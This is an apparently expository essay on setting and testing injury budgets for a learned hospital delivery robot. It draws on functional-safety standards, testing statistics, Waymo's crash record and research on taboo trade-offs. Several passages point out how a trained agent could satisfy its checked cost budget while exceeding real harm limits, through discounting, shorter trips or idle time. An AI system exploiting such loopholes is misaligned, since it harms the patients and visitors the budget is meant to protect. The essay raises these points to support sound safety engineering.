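| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The first scale is for functions needed at most once a year, such as shutting down a chemical plant in an emergency. A broken shutdown system does no harm until the emergency comes, so engineers care about the chance that it is broken at that moment. But a car needs steering all the time, and a dangerous steering failure causes trouble almost at once. For such functions, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* treats the hourly failure rate as equivalent to the rate of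 hazardous events.

Other industries count different things:

| Target | What it counts | Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, strictest level (cars) | Random hardware failures that break a safety goal | About 10⁻⁸ per hour | One safety goal, such as no airbag inflating without a crash |
| Aviation, catastrophic failures | Occurrences of a failure condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | One failure condition, such as losing control of the aircraft's pitch |
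| EU automated driving (indicative) | Deaths | 10⁻⁷ per hour of operation | The automated driving system as a whole |

ISO 26262 has four safety levels, A to D. Engineers choose a level by judging how badly people could be hurt, how often the driving situation arises, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) puts the targets for levels B and C at about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, ten times looser than the target for level D.

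The aviation limit for a single failure condition is stricter than the limit for the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective for all systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If about 100 failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each can have at most a hundredth of that rate.

Aviation regulators don't use probabilities for all equipment, though. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts emergency exits and lighting from this kind of analysis because evacuations differ too much for anyone to determine their probability. The agency instead requires particular design features or reliability tests for that equipment.

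The EU figure is the closest to a limit on total harm, but it is only a suggestion. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria under the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an example, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the risk is reasonable. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would run for about 5.5 million hours a year, so the figure would allow roughly one death every two years.

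The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to a draft of this rule because it didn't require recent accident data for the particular area and service. A company could, for example, judge automated valet parking against decades-old national figures for other vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since added technical requirements for valet parking so that manufacturers can sell such vehicles in unlimited numbers, but didn't change the footnote. The draft United Nations regulation uses the careful and competent driver as its standard.

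ISO and the IEC have also published a joint technical report on functional safety for AI, TR 5469 (2024). It classifies AI by what it does in a machine and how well existing safety standards can cover the technology, but it doesn't give learned software its own failure-rate scale. The two bodies then began a more detailed specification, TS 22440.

### From an hourly target to a budget per trip

Suppose a regulator tolerates r serious injuries per hour from the invented hospital robot. A trip lasts T hours, so it may cause rT serious injuries on average. If a fraction p of contacts causes a serious injury, a robot that averages J_c contacts per trip causes pJ_c serious injuries per trip. The regulator therefore requires

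pJ_c ≤ rT

and dividing by p gives the budget:

d = r·T/p

Take a target of one serious injury per ten million hours, so r is 10⁻⁷. A trip lasts a sixth of an hour, and 1 contact in 1,000 causes a serious injury. The budget is then

d = 10⁻⁷ × (1/6) / 0.001 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ contacts per trip

or one contact in 60,000 trips. A robot running day and night would take about 14 months to make that many trips.

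This is 600 times tighter than the hospital's budget of 0.01, which allows one serious injury in about 16,700 hours, or nearly two years of continuous running. If a thousand hospitals each ran one robot, the budget of 0.01 would allow more than one serious injury a day in total, compared with one every 14 months under the stricter target.

The hypothetical robot can't do useful work within the stricter budget. Even at half speed in the back corridor, it makes 0.001 contacts per trip, which is 60 times too many. A robot trained to meet the budget would stay in its dock for 59 of every 60 trips. The hospital would have to change the machine as well as the training, perhaps by adding softer bumpers to reduce p or a separate system that stops the robot before it touches anyone.

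The result also depends heavily on p, which is usually the least certain number in the formula. If only 1 contact in 10,000 caused a serious injury, the budget would be ten times looser. A company could therefore loosen its budget by commissioning a more optimistic estimate of p, without changing the regulator's target. A regulator should approve p and the evidence for it along with the budget.

### Discounting and trip length

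The formula holds only if J_c is an undiscounted count. If the training algorithm discounts future costs, the same budget allows more contacts. Suppose the robot acts once a second and the discount factor is 0.99. Over the 600 steps of a trip, the discount weights add up to about 100, so if contacts are spread evenly over the trip, each counts as about a sixth of a contact on average. An agent with a discounted budget of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ could then make about six times as many contacts as the regulator allows.

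Dividing the budget by six would fix this only if contacts were spread evenly. If they all happened in the last minute, when the robot enters a busy ward, the discounted budget would allow about 300 times as many contacts as it should. The safest remedy is to leave costs undiscounted, or at least to check the trained robot against the undiscounted budget.

Trips of different lengths are less of a problem, because T can be the average length. But training can change that average, and T has to be the average for the trained robot. If the robot learned to finish its trips in five minutes instead of ten, it would make twelve trips an hour instead of six. It could then meet its budget on every measure the engineer checked and still cause serious injuries at twice the tolerated hourly rate.

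An engineer could avoid this by limiting contacts per hour, at r/p = 10⁻⁴, but that would reward the robot for wasting time. An extra ten minutes in an empty corridor would lower its hourly rate without preventing any contacts, so the robot could hurry through the waiting area and still meet the limit. A maximum trip length would reduce this problem, as would a budget per delivery based on how long the delivery should take.

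Some targets need a further step, such as HSE's limits on the risk of death, which apply to one person over a year. If one porter works beside the robot all day and is involved in half of its contacts, the hospital has to calculate that porter's risk separately, because an average over trips would not show it.

### When training changes the harm per contact

The formula treats p as fixed, but how harmful a contact is depends partly on the robot's behaviour. The software update that halved contacts and made the robot faster also raised p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400. At the new value, meeting the regulator's target would require a budget of about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶, so the old budget would be 2.5 times too large.

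Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, found a similar pattern with a real robot arm. They trained one controller to pick up a cube and another to do the same task with extra penalties for collisions and excessive speed. In tests with a fixed bar in the way, the second controller averaged 0.42 collisions per test, compared with 0.74 for the first, and also hit the bar less often. But the average force during a collision was higher, at 32 newtons instead of 24. Each controller had only about 20 tests, so the difference in force may be partly chance. It still shows why an engineer should check an estimate of p before applying it to a different controller.

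A better method is to put severity into the cost function. Each contact's cost would be its estimated probability of causing a serious injury, based on the robot's speed and which part of the robot hit the person. The budget would then be rT, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ expected serious injuries per trip. Replacing several gentle contacts with one hard contact that carries the same total risk would not lower the robot's cost. The hospital would need a reasonable model of injuries, but it already relies on a cruder one when it assumes that p is the same for every contact.

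### Sharing a target among parts

A target for the whole robot also has to cover hazards other than contacts, such as a battery fire or a cabinet door trapping someone's fingers. If the hospital identified ten hazards, including contacts, and divided the target equally among them, as in the aviation example, contacts would get a tenth of it. The contact budget would fall to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, or about one contact in 600,000 trips. The shares need not be equal, and a hospital that could easily prevent battery fires might reasonably give more of the total to contacts.

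Engineers also have to divide a target among the parts of a single safety function. According to Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, they add the parts' hourly failure rates and compare the sum with the limit for the SIL. Suppose the robot's emergency stop has a sensor, a controller and a brake, with dangerous failure rates of 2 × 10⁻⁸, 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Each part alone would be well under the limit for SIL 3, but the stop fails if any of them does, so its total rate is 9 × 10⁻⁸, just under the limit.

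Backups work the other way, because an accident happens only if every layer of protection fails. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, describes a common calculation that multiplies the frequency of the initial problem by each layer's probability of failure. At half speed in the back corridor, the invented robot would make 0.001 contacts per trip. If a separate stopping system prevented 99 in every 100 of these, the rate would be

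0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ contacts per trip

which is within the regulator's budget of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for contacts. The learned policy alone would still be 60 times over, but the whole robot would meet the target and could deliver medicine on every trip.

Jahanian stresses that this multiplication works only if the layers are independent. If the stopping system used the same vision software as the policy, it would miss the same wheelchairs. If it prevented only half of the contacts the policy was about to make, the robot would average 0.0005 contacts per trip, 30 times the budget, even though the stopping system might have had a 99% success rate in separate tests on ordinary obstacles.

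### Why a SIL doesn't limit total harm

A manufacturer might advertise a "SIL 3 robot" because its emergency stop has fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Using that figure as r in the formula would not show that the robot meets a budget of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ contacts per trip, because the robot can hurt people while its emergency stop works, for instance by turning into someone too close for any brake to help. The stop can also fail without hurting anyone, if a technician finds the fault before the next emergency.

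The comparison also depends on what the manufacturer counts as a dangerous failure. The robot with a budget of 0.01 makes 0.06 contacts an hour. If every contact counted, its failure rate would be 6,000 times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1, and if only serious injuries counted, it would be six times the highest rate allowed. Neither figure gives the robot a SIL, because neither refers to a defined safety function.

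Engineers could claim only limited credit for a learned policy, even one with a very good record. Under IEC 61508, they can't claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system unless they developed it to the standard. This prevents them from using an optimistic claim about the controller to justify a weaker emergency stop.

### SILs for machine-learning components

Lohn compared SILs with the error rates of AI systems to show designers how far they had to go. The best image classifiers in 2020 put the right label among their top five guesses somewhat less than 99% of the time. With more than one error in 100 uses, Lohn placed them at the lowest level of the on-demand scale. A system that classified ten images a second would do far worse on an hourly scale. It would process 36,000 images an hour, so even a limit of one error per thousand hours would require an accuracy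 of

1 − 0.001/36,000 ≈ 0.99999997

and that limit is 100 times looser than the loosest one for SIL 1. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, make a similar comparison with classifiers that had an error rate of about 1%.

These comparisons show that a small error rate per image can become a very large one per hour. They are much less useful as estimates of danger, because they count every wrong label as a dangerous failure (p = 1 in the conversion formula). Mistaking one breed of dog for another doesn't endanger a car, and a car that misses a pedestrian in a single frame will probably detect them in the next. Goldman and Tsotsos acknowledge that many errors would be harmless and that other parts of the car could catch some of the rest. Lohn adds that SILs apply to whole functions, which engineers can build from less reliable parts. The on-demand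 scale is also the wrong one for a classifier that a car uses several times a second.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, ask what it would take for a learned component to satisfy the standards. They suggest five approaches:

- an independent monitor that stops the system or substitutes a safe output;
- three or more learned components that different teams build with different models and data;
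- an assessment of how the developers trained the component;
- a measured rate of dangerous failures;
- evidence of safe operation in past use.

The measured failure rate is the closest to a cost budget, but Morikawa and Matsubara read the current standards as not allowing a software safety requirement to include a probability of not being met. A hospital would be including such a probability if it wrote "at most 0.01 contacts per trip" as the safety requirement for its learned policy.

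The independent monitor avoids this problem because it takes over the SIL, so the learned component no longer needs one. The hospital could keep its cost budget as a training target and rely on a conventional stopping system to satisfy the standard. This seems the most practical of the five for the delivery robot, as long as the monitor can recognise a person without the learned software. Using several learned components is riskier, because three teams could easily collect training data that all lacks the same model of wheelchair.

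### The robot arm with a SIL 2 rating

Abbas and colleagues assigned SIL 2 to both of their learned controllers, with help from an industrial safety expert. They calculated the probability of failure on demand by dividing the number of collisions and speed violations by the total number of control steps.

| Controller | Setting | Steps per violation | Reported probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
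| Ordinary | Simulation | 594 | 0.0017 |
| With safety penalties | Simulation | 550 | 0.0018 |
| Ordinary | Real arm | 440 | 0.0023 |
| With safety penalties | Real arm | 742 | 0.0013 |

All four probabilities fall between 0.001 and 0.01, the on-demand band for SIL 2. The controller not trained for safety therefore got the same grade as the one trained with safety penalties, and did slightly better in simulation.

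The main mistake is to treat each control step as a demand. These controllers move the arm continuously, so the hourly failure limits apply. The better controller on the real arm averaged about one violation every 742 steps, which would be about five an hour if each step took one second. SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. For 742 steps to last that long, each would have to take about eight weeks.

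Treating each attempt to pick up the cube as a demand would make more sense, but the controller would still miss SIL 1. On the real arm with no bar in the way, the controller with safety penalties averaged 0.4 collisions per test, including bumps into the cube. If even a quarter of those were dangerous, about one attempt in ten would include a dangerous collision, which is too many for SIL 1.

It isn't clear that any of the collisions were dangerous. Abbas and colleagues say that the failures in their setup were non-hazardous, but if so, the violations can't be used to estimate a rate of dangerous failures. The published formula also produces a large negative number instead of a probability with the values they give, so the reported figures can only come from the reciprocals.

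The samples are small as well, with about 40 real tests per controller and 500 simulated episodes. No people took part, and the only obstacle was a fixed bar. A SIL would also require evidence about how the engineers developed the software, which a count of violations can't provide.

The data therefore can't support a claim of SIL 2 or any other level. They can support a modest comparison of two controllers on one task, with mixed results. On the real arm, speed violations rose after the safety penalties were added, from 0.2 to 1.05 per test without the bar and from 0.26 to 2.05 with it.

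Abbas and colleagues note that factories already surround such arms with safety-rated scanners, relays and emergency stops. A SIL could properly apply to one of those safety functions. The learned controller's violations would help engineers estimate how often that function must act, and therefore which of the two scales applies.

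## Can testing show that a very low target is met?

A hospital could check its budget of 0.01 contacts per trip within days. Checking the stricter budget of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which follows from a target of one serious injury per ten million hours, would take one robot years. Checking the injury target itself would take thousands of years. The same short calculation gives all three estimates.

### How long the robot must run without a contact

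Suppose every trip has the same probability p of a contact, and trips don't affect one another. The chance of n trips in a row without a contact is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The hospital wants a test that a robot at the limit would rarely pass. If it will tolerate a chance α of passing such a robot, it needs e^(−np) ≤ α, which gives

n ≥ ln(1/α) / p

At the usual 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the robot must complete about 3/p trips without a contact. The budget of 0.01 requires 300 trips, or 50 hours. The stricter budget requires about 180,000 trips, or 30,000 hours, which is 3.4 years of running day and night.

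That figure relies on the assumption that 1 contact in 1,000 causes a serious injury. To show directly that the injury target is met, the hospital would need about 30 million hours (3/10⁻⁷) without a serious injury, which would take one robot about 3,400 years.

The rule limits the share of trips with a contact, so it matches the budget only if the robot stops after its first contact. Otherwise, a robot that makes 100 contacts on 1 trip in 1,000 would average ten times the looser budget and still have a 74% chance of passing the 300-trip test.

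### When a contact happens during the test

The test can continue after one contact, but it must be longer. With m = np, the hospital needs the chance of at most one contact, e^(−m)(1 + m), to be no more than 0.05. That requires m to be about 4.74 instead of 3, so testing the stricter budget takes 285,000 trips. Testing the injury target would take 47 million hours with one serious injury.

The hospital has to choose the rule before testing starts. If it plans for 180,000 trips, sees a contact, and only then extends the test to 285,000, a robot exactly at the limit gets two chances and passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Belzner and Wirsing use a procedure with no fixed length, which runs episodes until the results give enough confidence that the robot meets or misses the requirement. This is convenient, but it gives a borderline robot many chances to pass.

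Allowing some contacts also makes a good robot less likely to fail the test. In the back corridor, the invented robot makes 0.002 contacts per trip, a fifth of the looser budget, yet it would fail the 300-trip test 45% of the time. Suppose the hospital instead runs 1,000 trips, which takes a week, and passes the robot if it makes at most four contacts. A robot at the limit of 0.01 contacts per trip passes about 3% of the time, while the robot in the back corridor passes about 95% of the time.

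An agent that maximises reward uses its whole cost budget, so a robot trained with a budget of 0.01 contacts per trip will almost always fail a test designed to show that it makes fewer than that. The engineer has to train it with a smaller budget than the one the hospital will test.

### The view from 1993

Safety engineers faced the same problem long before learned policies were common. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such software runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Observing the first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

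Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failing should expect only an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. By that reasoning, after 3.4 years without a contact, the hospital has about an even chance of a contact in the next 3.4 years. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused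 an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Standards have not resolved this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also notes that such testing is hard at very high levels of reliability. By the rule above, showing that software meets even the loosest SIL 4 limit for continuous use, 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, would take 300 million failure-free hours.

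### What 271 million driverless miles can establish

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied these statistics to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The table gives the distance a driverless fleet would need to drive to support each of three claims at 95% confidence.

| Claim about the fleet | Deaths | Reported injuries |
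|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Its rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Its rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The last row also assumes that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars to the public.

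The statistics still hold, but fleets have grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. Quartz (2026) put the total at just over 220 million through March, so the fleet must have added about 50 million miles in three months. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical 100-car fleet would need more than two years to drive that far.

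Waymo compares its crashes with those of average human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates imply about 180 injury crashes and three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles. Although three is a small number, the method used for the robot gives 95% confidence that the true rate of these serious crashes is below 0.029 per million miles, about one-seventh of the human rate.

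Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show with statistical significance whether they cause fewer deaths, so Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. Their total is very close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's table, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. With one death, it rises to 435 million. The national death rate also covers freeways and rural roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

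Showing that a system meets the European Union's example of an acceptable rate, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, which the fleet would reach by the end of 2028 at its current pace. Showing that it meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour would take 75 billion miles without a death.

Even the well-established rates have a limited scope. The comparison leaves out freeways, the cities have little snow, and the human rates don't account for the time of day. Waymo also pools all its software releases, because splitting the miles between them would make the comparison less precise. Regulators had to let the cars carry passengers before most of this evidence could accumulate. Waymo says it decides whether a release is safe enough by other means, including a safety case.

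### When the software or the building changes

Pooling is a serious problem for a system that keeps learning. If the invented hospital retrained its robot every month, each version would make about 4,300 trips. Even if a version had no contacts, those trips would show only that its rate is below about one contact in 1,400 trips. The stricter budget requires showing a limit roughly 40 times lower.

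The hospital can't assume that each version is at least as safe as the one before. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even an ordinary bug fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this fault could be than the one it replaced. The assumption is even weaker after retraining, which can change the robot's behaviour in many situations at once.

A change in surroundings, such as the new spinal clinic, can also undermine the evidence. If only 1 in 100 of the robot's 180,000 contact-free trips included a wheelchair, the record shows only that the contact rate on such trips is below 1 in 600. Once the clinic raised the share of these trips to 1 in 10, contacts with wheelchairs alone could occur on 1 in 6,000 of all trips, ten times the stricter budget, and still be consistent with the record.

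Goldman and Tsotsos raise the same problem for image classifiers. If a hospital's X-rays don't change much from year to year, collecting every X-ray it takes for a year gives it something close to a random sample of its own X-rays, but not of another hospital's. They point to classifiers that did much worse on new test images, even though researchers had collected those images the same way as the originals.

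Old evidence still has some value, though. In Lohn's experiments, image classifiers' performance fell gradually as the images became less like those in training, sometimes at a rate comparable to humans'. A hospital that moves its robot to a similar ward could reasonably give the earlier record some weight, as long as it can explain why the wards are similar.

### Starting with some confidence

Unlike the zero-failure rule, Bayesian methods use what the hospital knows before the test. They start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible contact rates, and update it with the test results. But when the test produces few or no events, the answer depends heavily on the prior, which engineers often choose for mathematical convenience.

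*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious approach called conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only the lowest rate that is physically plausible and how confident they are that the system already meets some ambitious goal. The method then uses the prior that gives the least reassuring answer among all those that fit these statements.

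If no event occurs and the rates are very small, their theorem gives approximately

n ≥ ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

where

- p is the limit the engineer wants to demonstrate;
- c is the confidence the engineer wants at the end;
- ε is the ambitious goal, which is lower than p;
- θ is the engineer's confidence before the test that the system meets the goal.

Here, p is the stricter contact budget and ε is a tenth of it. If the engineer is 90% confident beforehand that the robot meets the goal, the robot needs about 50,000 contact-free trips, compared with 180,000 under the ordinary rule. With 50% confidence, it needs 196,000, slightly more than under the ordinary rule. With 95% confidence, it needs none.

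The saving therefore comes almost entirely from the engineer's earlier confidence, which itself needs evidence. A good record with similar products can provide some. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes would give a chance of about 92%. But somebody would first have to show that those ten products met the goal and that the new one resembles them.

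Zhao and colleagues suggest using a simple safety subsystem as a more practical source. This subsystem doesn't use machine learning, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. For the hospital robot, it could be the separate stopping system.

A single contact can greatly increase the number of trips needed under this method. Suppose the lowest plausible rate is one contact in 100 million trips. After one contact, the robot with 90% prior confidence would need about 490,000 trips, compared with 285,000 under the ordinary rule. Under the least reassuring prior, a robot that meets its goal is almost perfect, so a contact strongly suggests that this robot doesn't meet it.

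The test log also has to record what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong. It intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. If the log records only that there were four failures, an assessor can't tell how many were missed dangers. The paper shows that even assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

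### Looking for trouble in a simulator

In a simulator, the number of test hours is hardly an obstacle. A thousand copies of the invented robot, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 30 million hours in 30 hours. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation and about 20 million on public roads.

It is hard to know whether the simulator is accurate about rare events. If it leaves out something that causes one serious injury per million real hours, such as wet floors that lengthen the robot's stopping distance, the robot could pass the simulated test and still have ten times its target injury rate. Checking the simulator against reality at that level of detail would take as long as testing the robot directly.

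Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated trips by making dangerous situations more common and then correcting for it. The engineer estimates the contact rate as

(1/n) Σ Cᵢ · f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the number of contacts on simulated trip i, f(xᵢ) is the probability of that trip's circumstances in the real hospital, and g(xᵢ) is their probability in the simulator.

Suppose the invented robot can hit someone only when a visitor steps out in front of it, which happens on 1 trip in 1,000. The engineer simulates only those trips, so each simulated contact counts as a thousandth of a contact. The stricter budget then corresponds to a contact on 1 simulated trip in 60, and 180 simulated trips without a contact would be enough.

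But if visitors really step out on 1 trip in 100, the true contact rate could be ten times the limit. The result would also leave out contacts that start in other ways. Salako and Muhammad observe that such methods typically need validated simulation models or other detailed information that an assessor may not have.

In an adversarial search, an algorithm deliberately looks for failures. It might vary a simulated visitor's speed, direction and choice of wheelchair, keeping the changes that bring the robot closer to a contact. This is a good way to find faults that would take thousands of years to appear in ordinary use, but it doesn't produce a contact rate because it doesn't account for how often each situation arises. If the search finds no failures, the hospital can conclude only that this particular search found none in this simulator.

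Replaying known accidents is another way to study rare harm. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence that the software avoids fatal mistakes that people make. Replays can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make, because those mistakes don't appear in crashes between human drivers.

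### Predicting rare events from common ones

The contact test needs a thousandth as many hours as the injury test because it uses contacts to predict injuries. Waymo's figures show how far off such a prediction can be. Human drivers have one crash with a serious injury or death for every 18 injury crashes. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would have been that serious, but about three were.

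The prediction was too pessimistic by a factor of three, which is safer than being too optimistic. The same method would be too optimistic for a system whose rare failures were worse than its common ones suggested. A hospital that used the ratio of contacts to injuries from its human porters could make either mistake.

Extrapolating from separate parts is risky too. Butler and Finelli describe three versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together only about once in several billion hours. But they might share a weakness and fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. They could make the same mistake about the robot's learned policy and its stopping system.

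Zhao and colleagues also reject safety claims based on extrapolating the trend in disengagements, but they think such forecasts can help a company plan its testing.

### Which budgets a hospital can test

The table applies the zero-failure rule to several targets. It assumes that the robots share the same software and work in similar hospitals.

| Target for the invented robot | Hours needed without an event | One robot | 100 robots |
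|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 contacts per trip | 50 | 2 days | 30 minutes |
| 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ contacts per trip | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 13 days |
| 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ serious injuries per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

A single hospital can make the budget of 0.01 a tested requirement, and could repeat the week-long test after every retraining. A manufacturer with a large pilot fleet can do the same with the stricter contact budget, as long as it doesn't change the software during the test. In both cases, the specification should state the confidence level and how many contacts the robot may make before it fails the test.

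Testing can't show that either injury target is met before the robot goes into service. Either target can still guide the design, but the manufacturer would need other evidence to support it, such as measurements of how hard the robot hits people and proof that the stopping system doesn't fail in the same situations as the policy. The manufacturer could also deploy the robot in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a method that limits early use to contain the risk and allows more use as the record of safe operation grows.

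Testing can't confirm in a reasonable time that a robot meets the injury target, but experience with the robot could quickly show that it doesn't. A robot that met the target of 10⁻⁷ would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring anyone in its first year of continuous running. If a robot did seriously injure someone in that year, the hospital should assume that it doesn't meet the target until somebody shows otherwise.

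## Why a cap is easier to defend in public than a price

A hospital that has chosen and tested a budget of 0.01 contacts per trip still has to defend it to patients, reporters and perhaps a jury. It can say that it set a limit and the robot stayed within it. A hospital that used a penalty weight would have to say how much it was willing to give up to avoid injuring someone, which sounds much worse, even if its robot is just as safe.

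Psychologists use the term "taboo trade-off" for an explicit exchange of something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. Fiske and Tetlock write in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked to put a money value on their children or on acts of friendship find the question offensive as well as difficult. One explanation is that naming a price does damage in itself, because a parent willing to put a price on a child has already failed as a parent.

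### The hospital director who took too long

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested reactions to such trade-offs by having 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost the hospital $1 million, which Robert could otherwise spend on things like better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In the other version, there is only one liver, and Robert has to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred.

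Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly. Others read that he found it very difficult and thought about it for a long time. Participants then rated how bad, foolish, unfair, immoral and disgusting the decision was, among other things. The table gives their average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What Robert did | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
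|---|---|---|
| Spent the $1 million on other hospital needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Spent the $1 million on saving Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Gave the only liver to the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Gave the only liver to Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

Most people thought Robert was right to pay for the transplant, but their outrage more than doubled if he had first thought about the money for a long time. When he had to choose between two children, thinking for a long time made people less angry with him.

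Participants who read about the $1 million were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign (4.88 out of 7, compared with 4.06). Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing and suggest that merely reading about the exchange left people feeling tainted. They concede that the story may instead have made participants think hospitals needed more help.

People don't all share the same taboos. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups about ordinary purchases, such as food and houses, and about trade in things like votes, body organs and adoption rights. Average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the taboo trades. Liberals, conservatives and socialists objected to the taboo trades, but libertarians hardly minded them, although the sample included only 12 libertarians.

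Johnny is also a named child who will die without the money. A robot's budget concerns a small risk to visitors nobody can identify in advance, so it would probably provoke less anger.

### Calling the same choice routine or tragic

Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off when somebody presents it as a routine choice between two ordinary things or a tragic choice between two sacred ones. For example, opposition to organ sales softened when people were convinced that the sales would save lives, and that the poor would get help buying organs and would not have to sell their own out of desperation.

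Small differences in wording can matter too. *Essays on the Cost-Benefit Administrative State* (Chen, 2017) describes a study in which Tetlock asked Americans about the budget for a clean-up programme. They preferred a recommendation to cut the programme on moral principle over one to keep it because the lives it saved had a high dollar value. But they found a vague reference to "all the relevant costs and benefits" as acceptable as an appeal to moral principle. Tetlock inferred that people object to having the trade-off spelled out, not to weighing costs against benefits.

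If that is right, a cap has an advantage unrelated to safety. It lets the hospital tell people how much harm to expect without saying what the hospital would have had to give up to reduce that harm.

### Jurors and companies that do the sums

The economist W. Kip Viscusi thinks that companies should weigh the cost of safety measures against their benefits, as government agencies do. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a description of a car accident. The descriptions differed in whether and how the manufacturer had analysed the risk and cost of a safety measure beforehand. Participants then decided whether the company should pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate the victim.

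Participants in Viscusi's study awarded punitive damages more often against companies that had analyzed whether a safety measure was worth its cost, even when the analysis was sound. They also awarded larger damages when the company had placed a higher dollar value on its customers' lives, apparently because they used that figure as a starting point. Viscusi thinks an analysis showing that a measure cost more than it was worth should protect a company from punishment.

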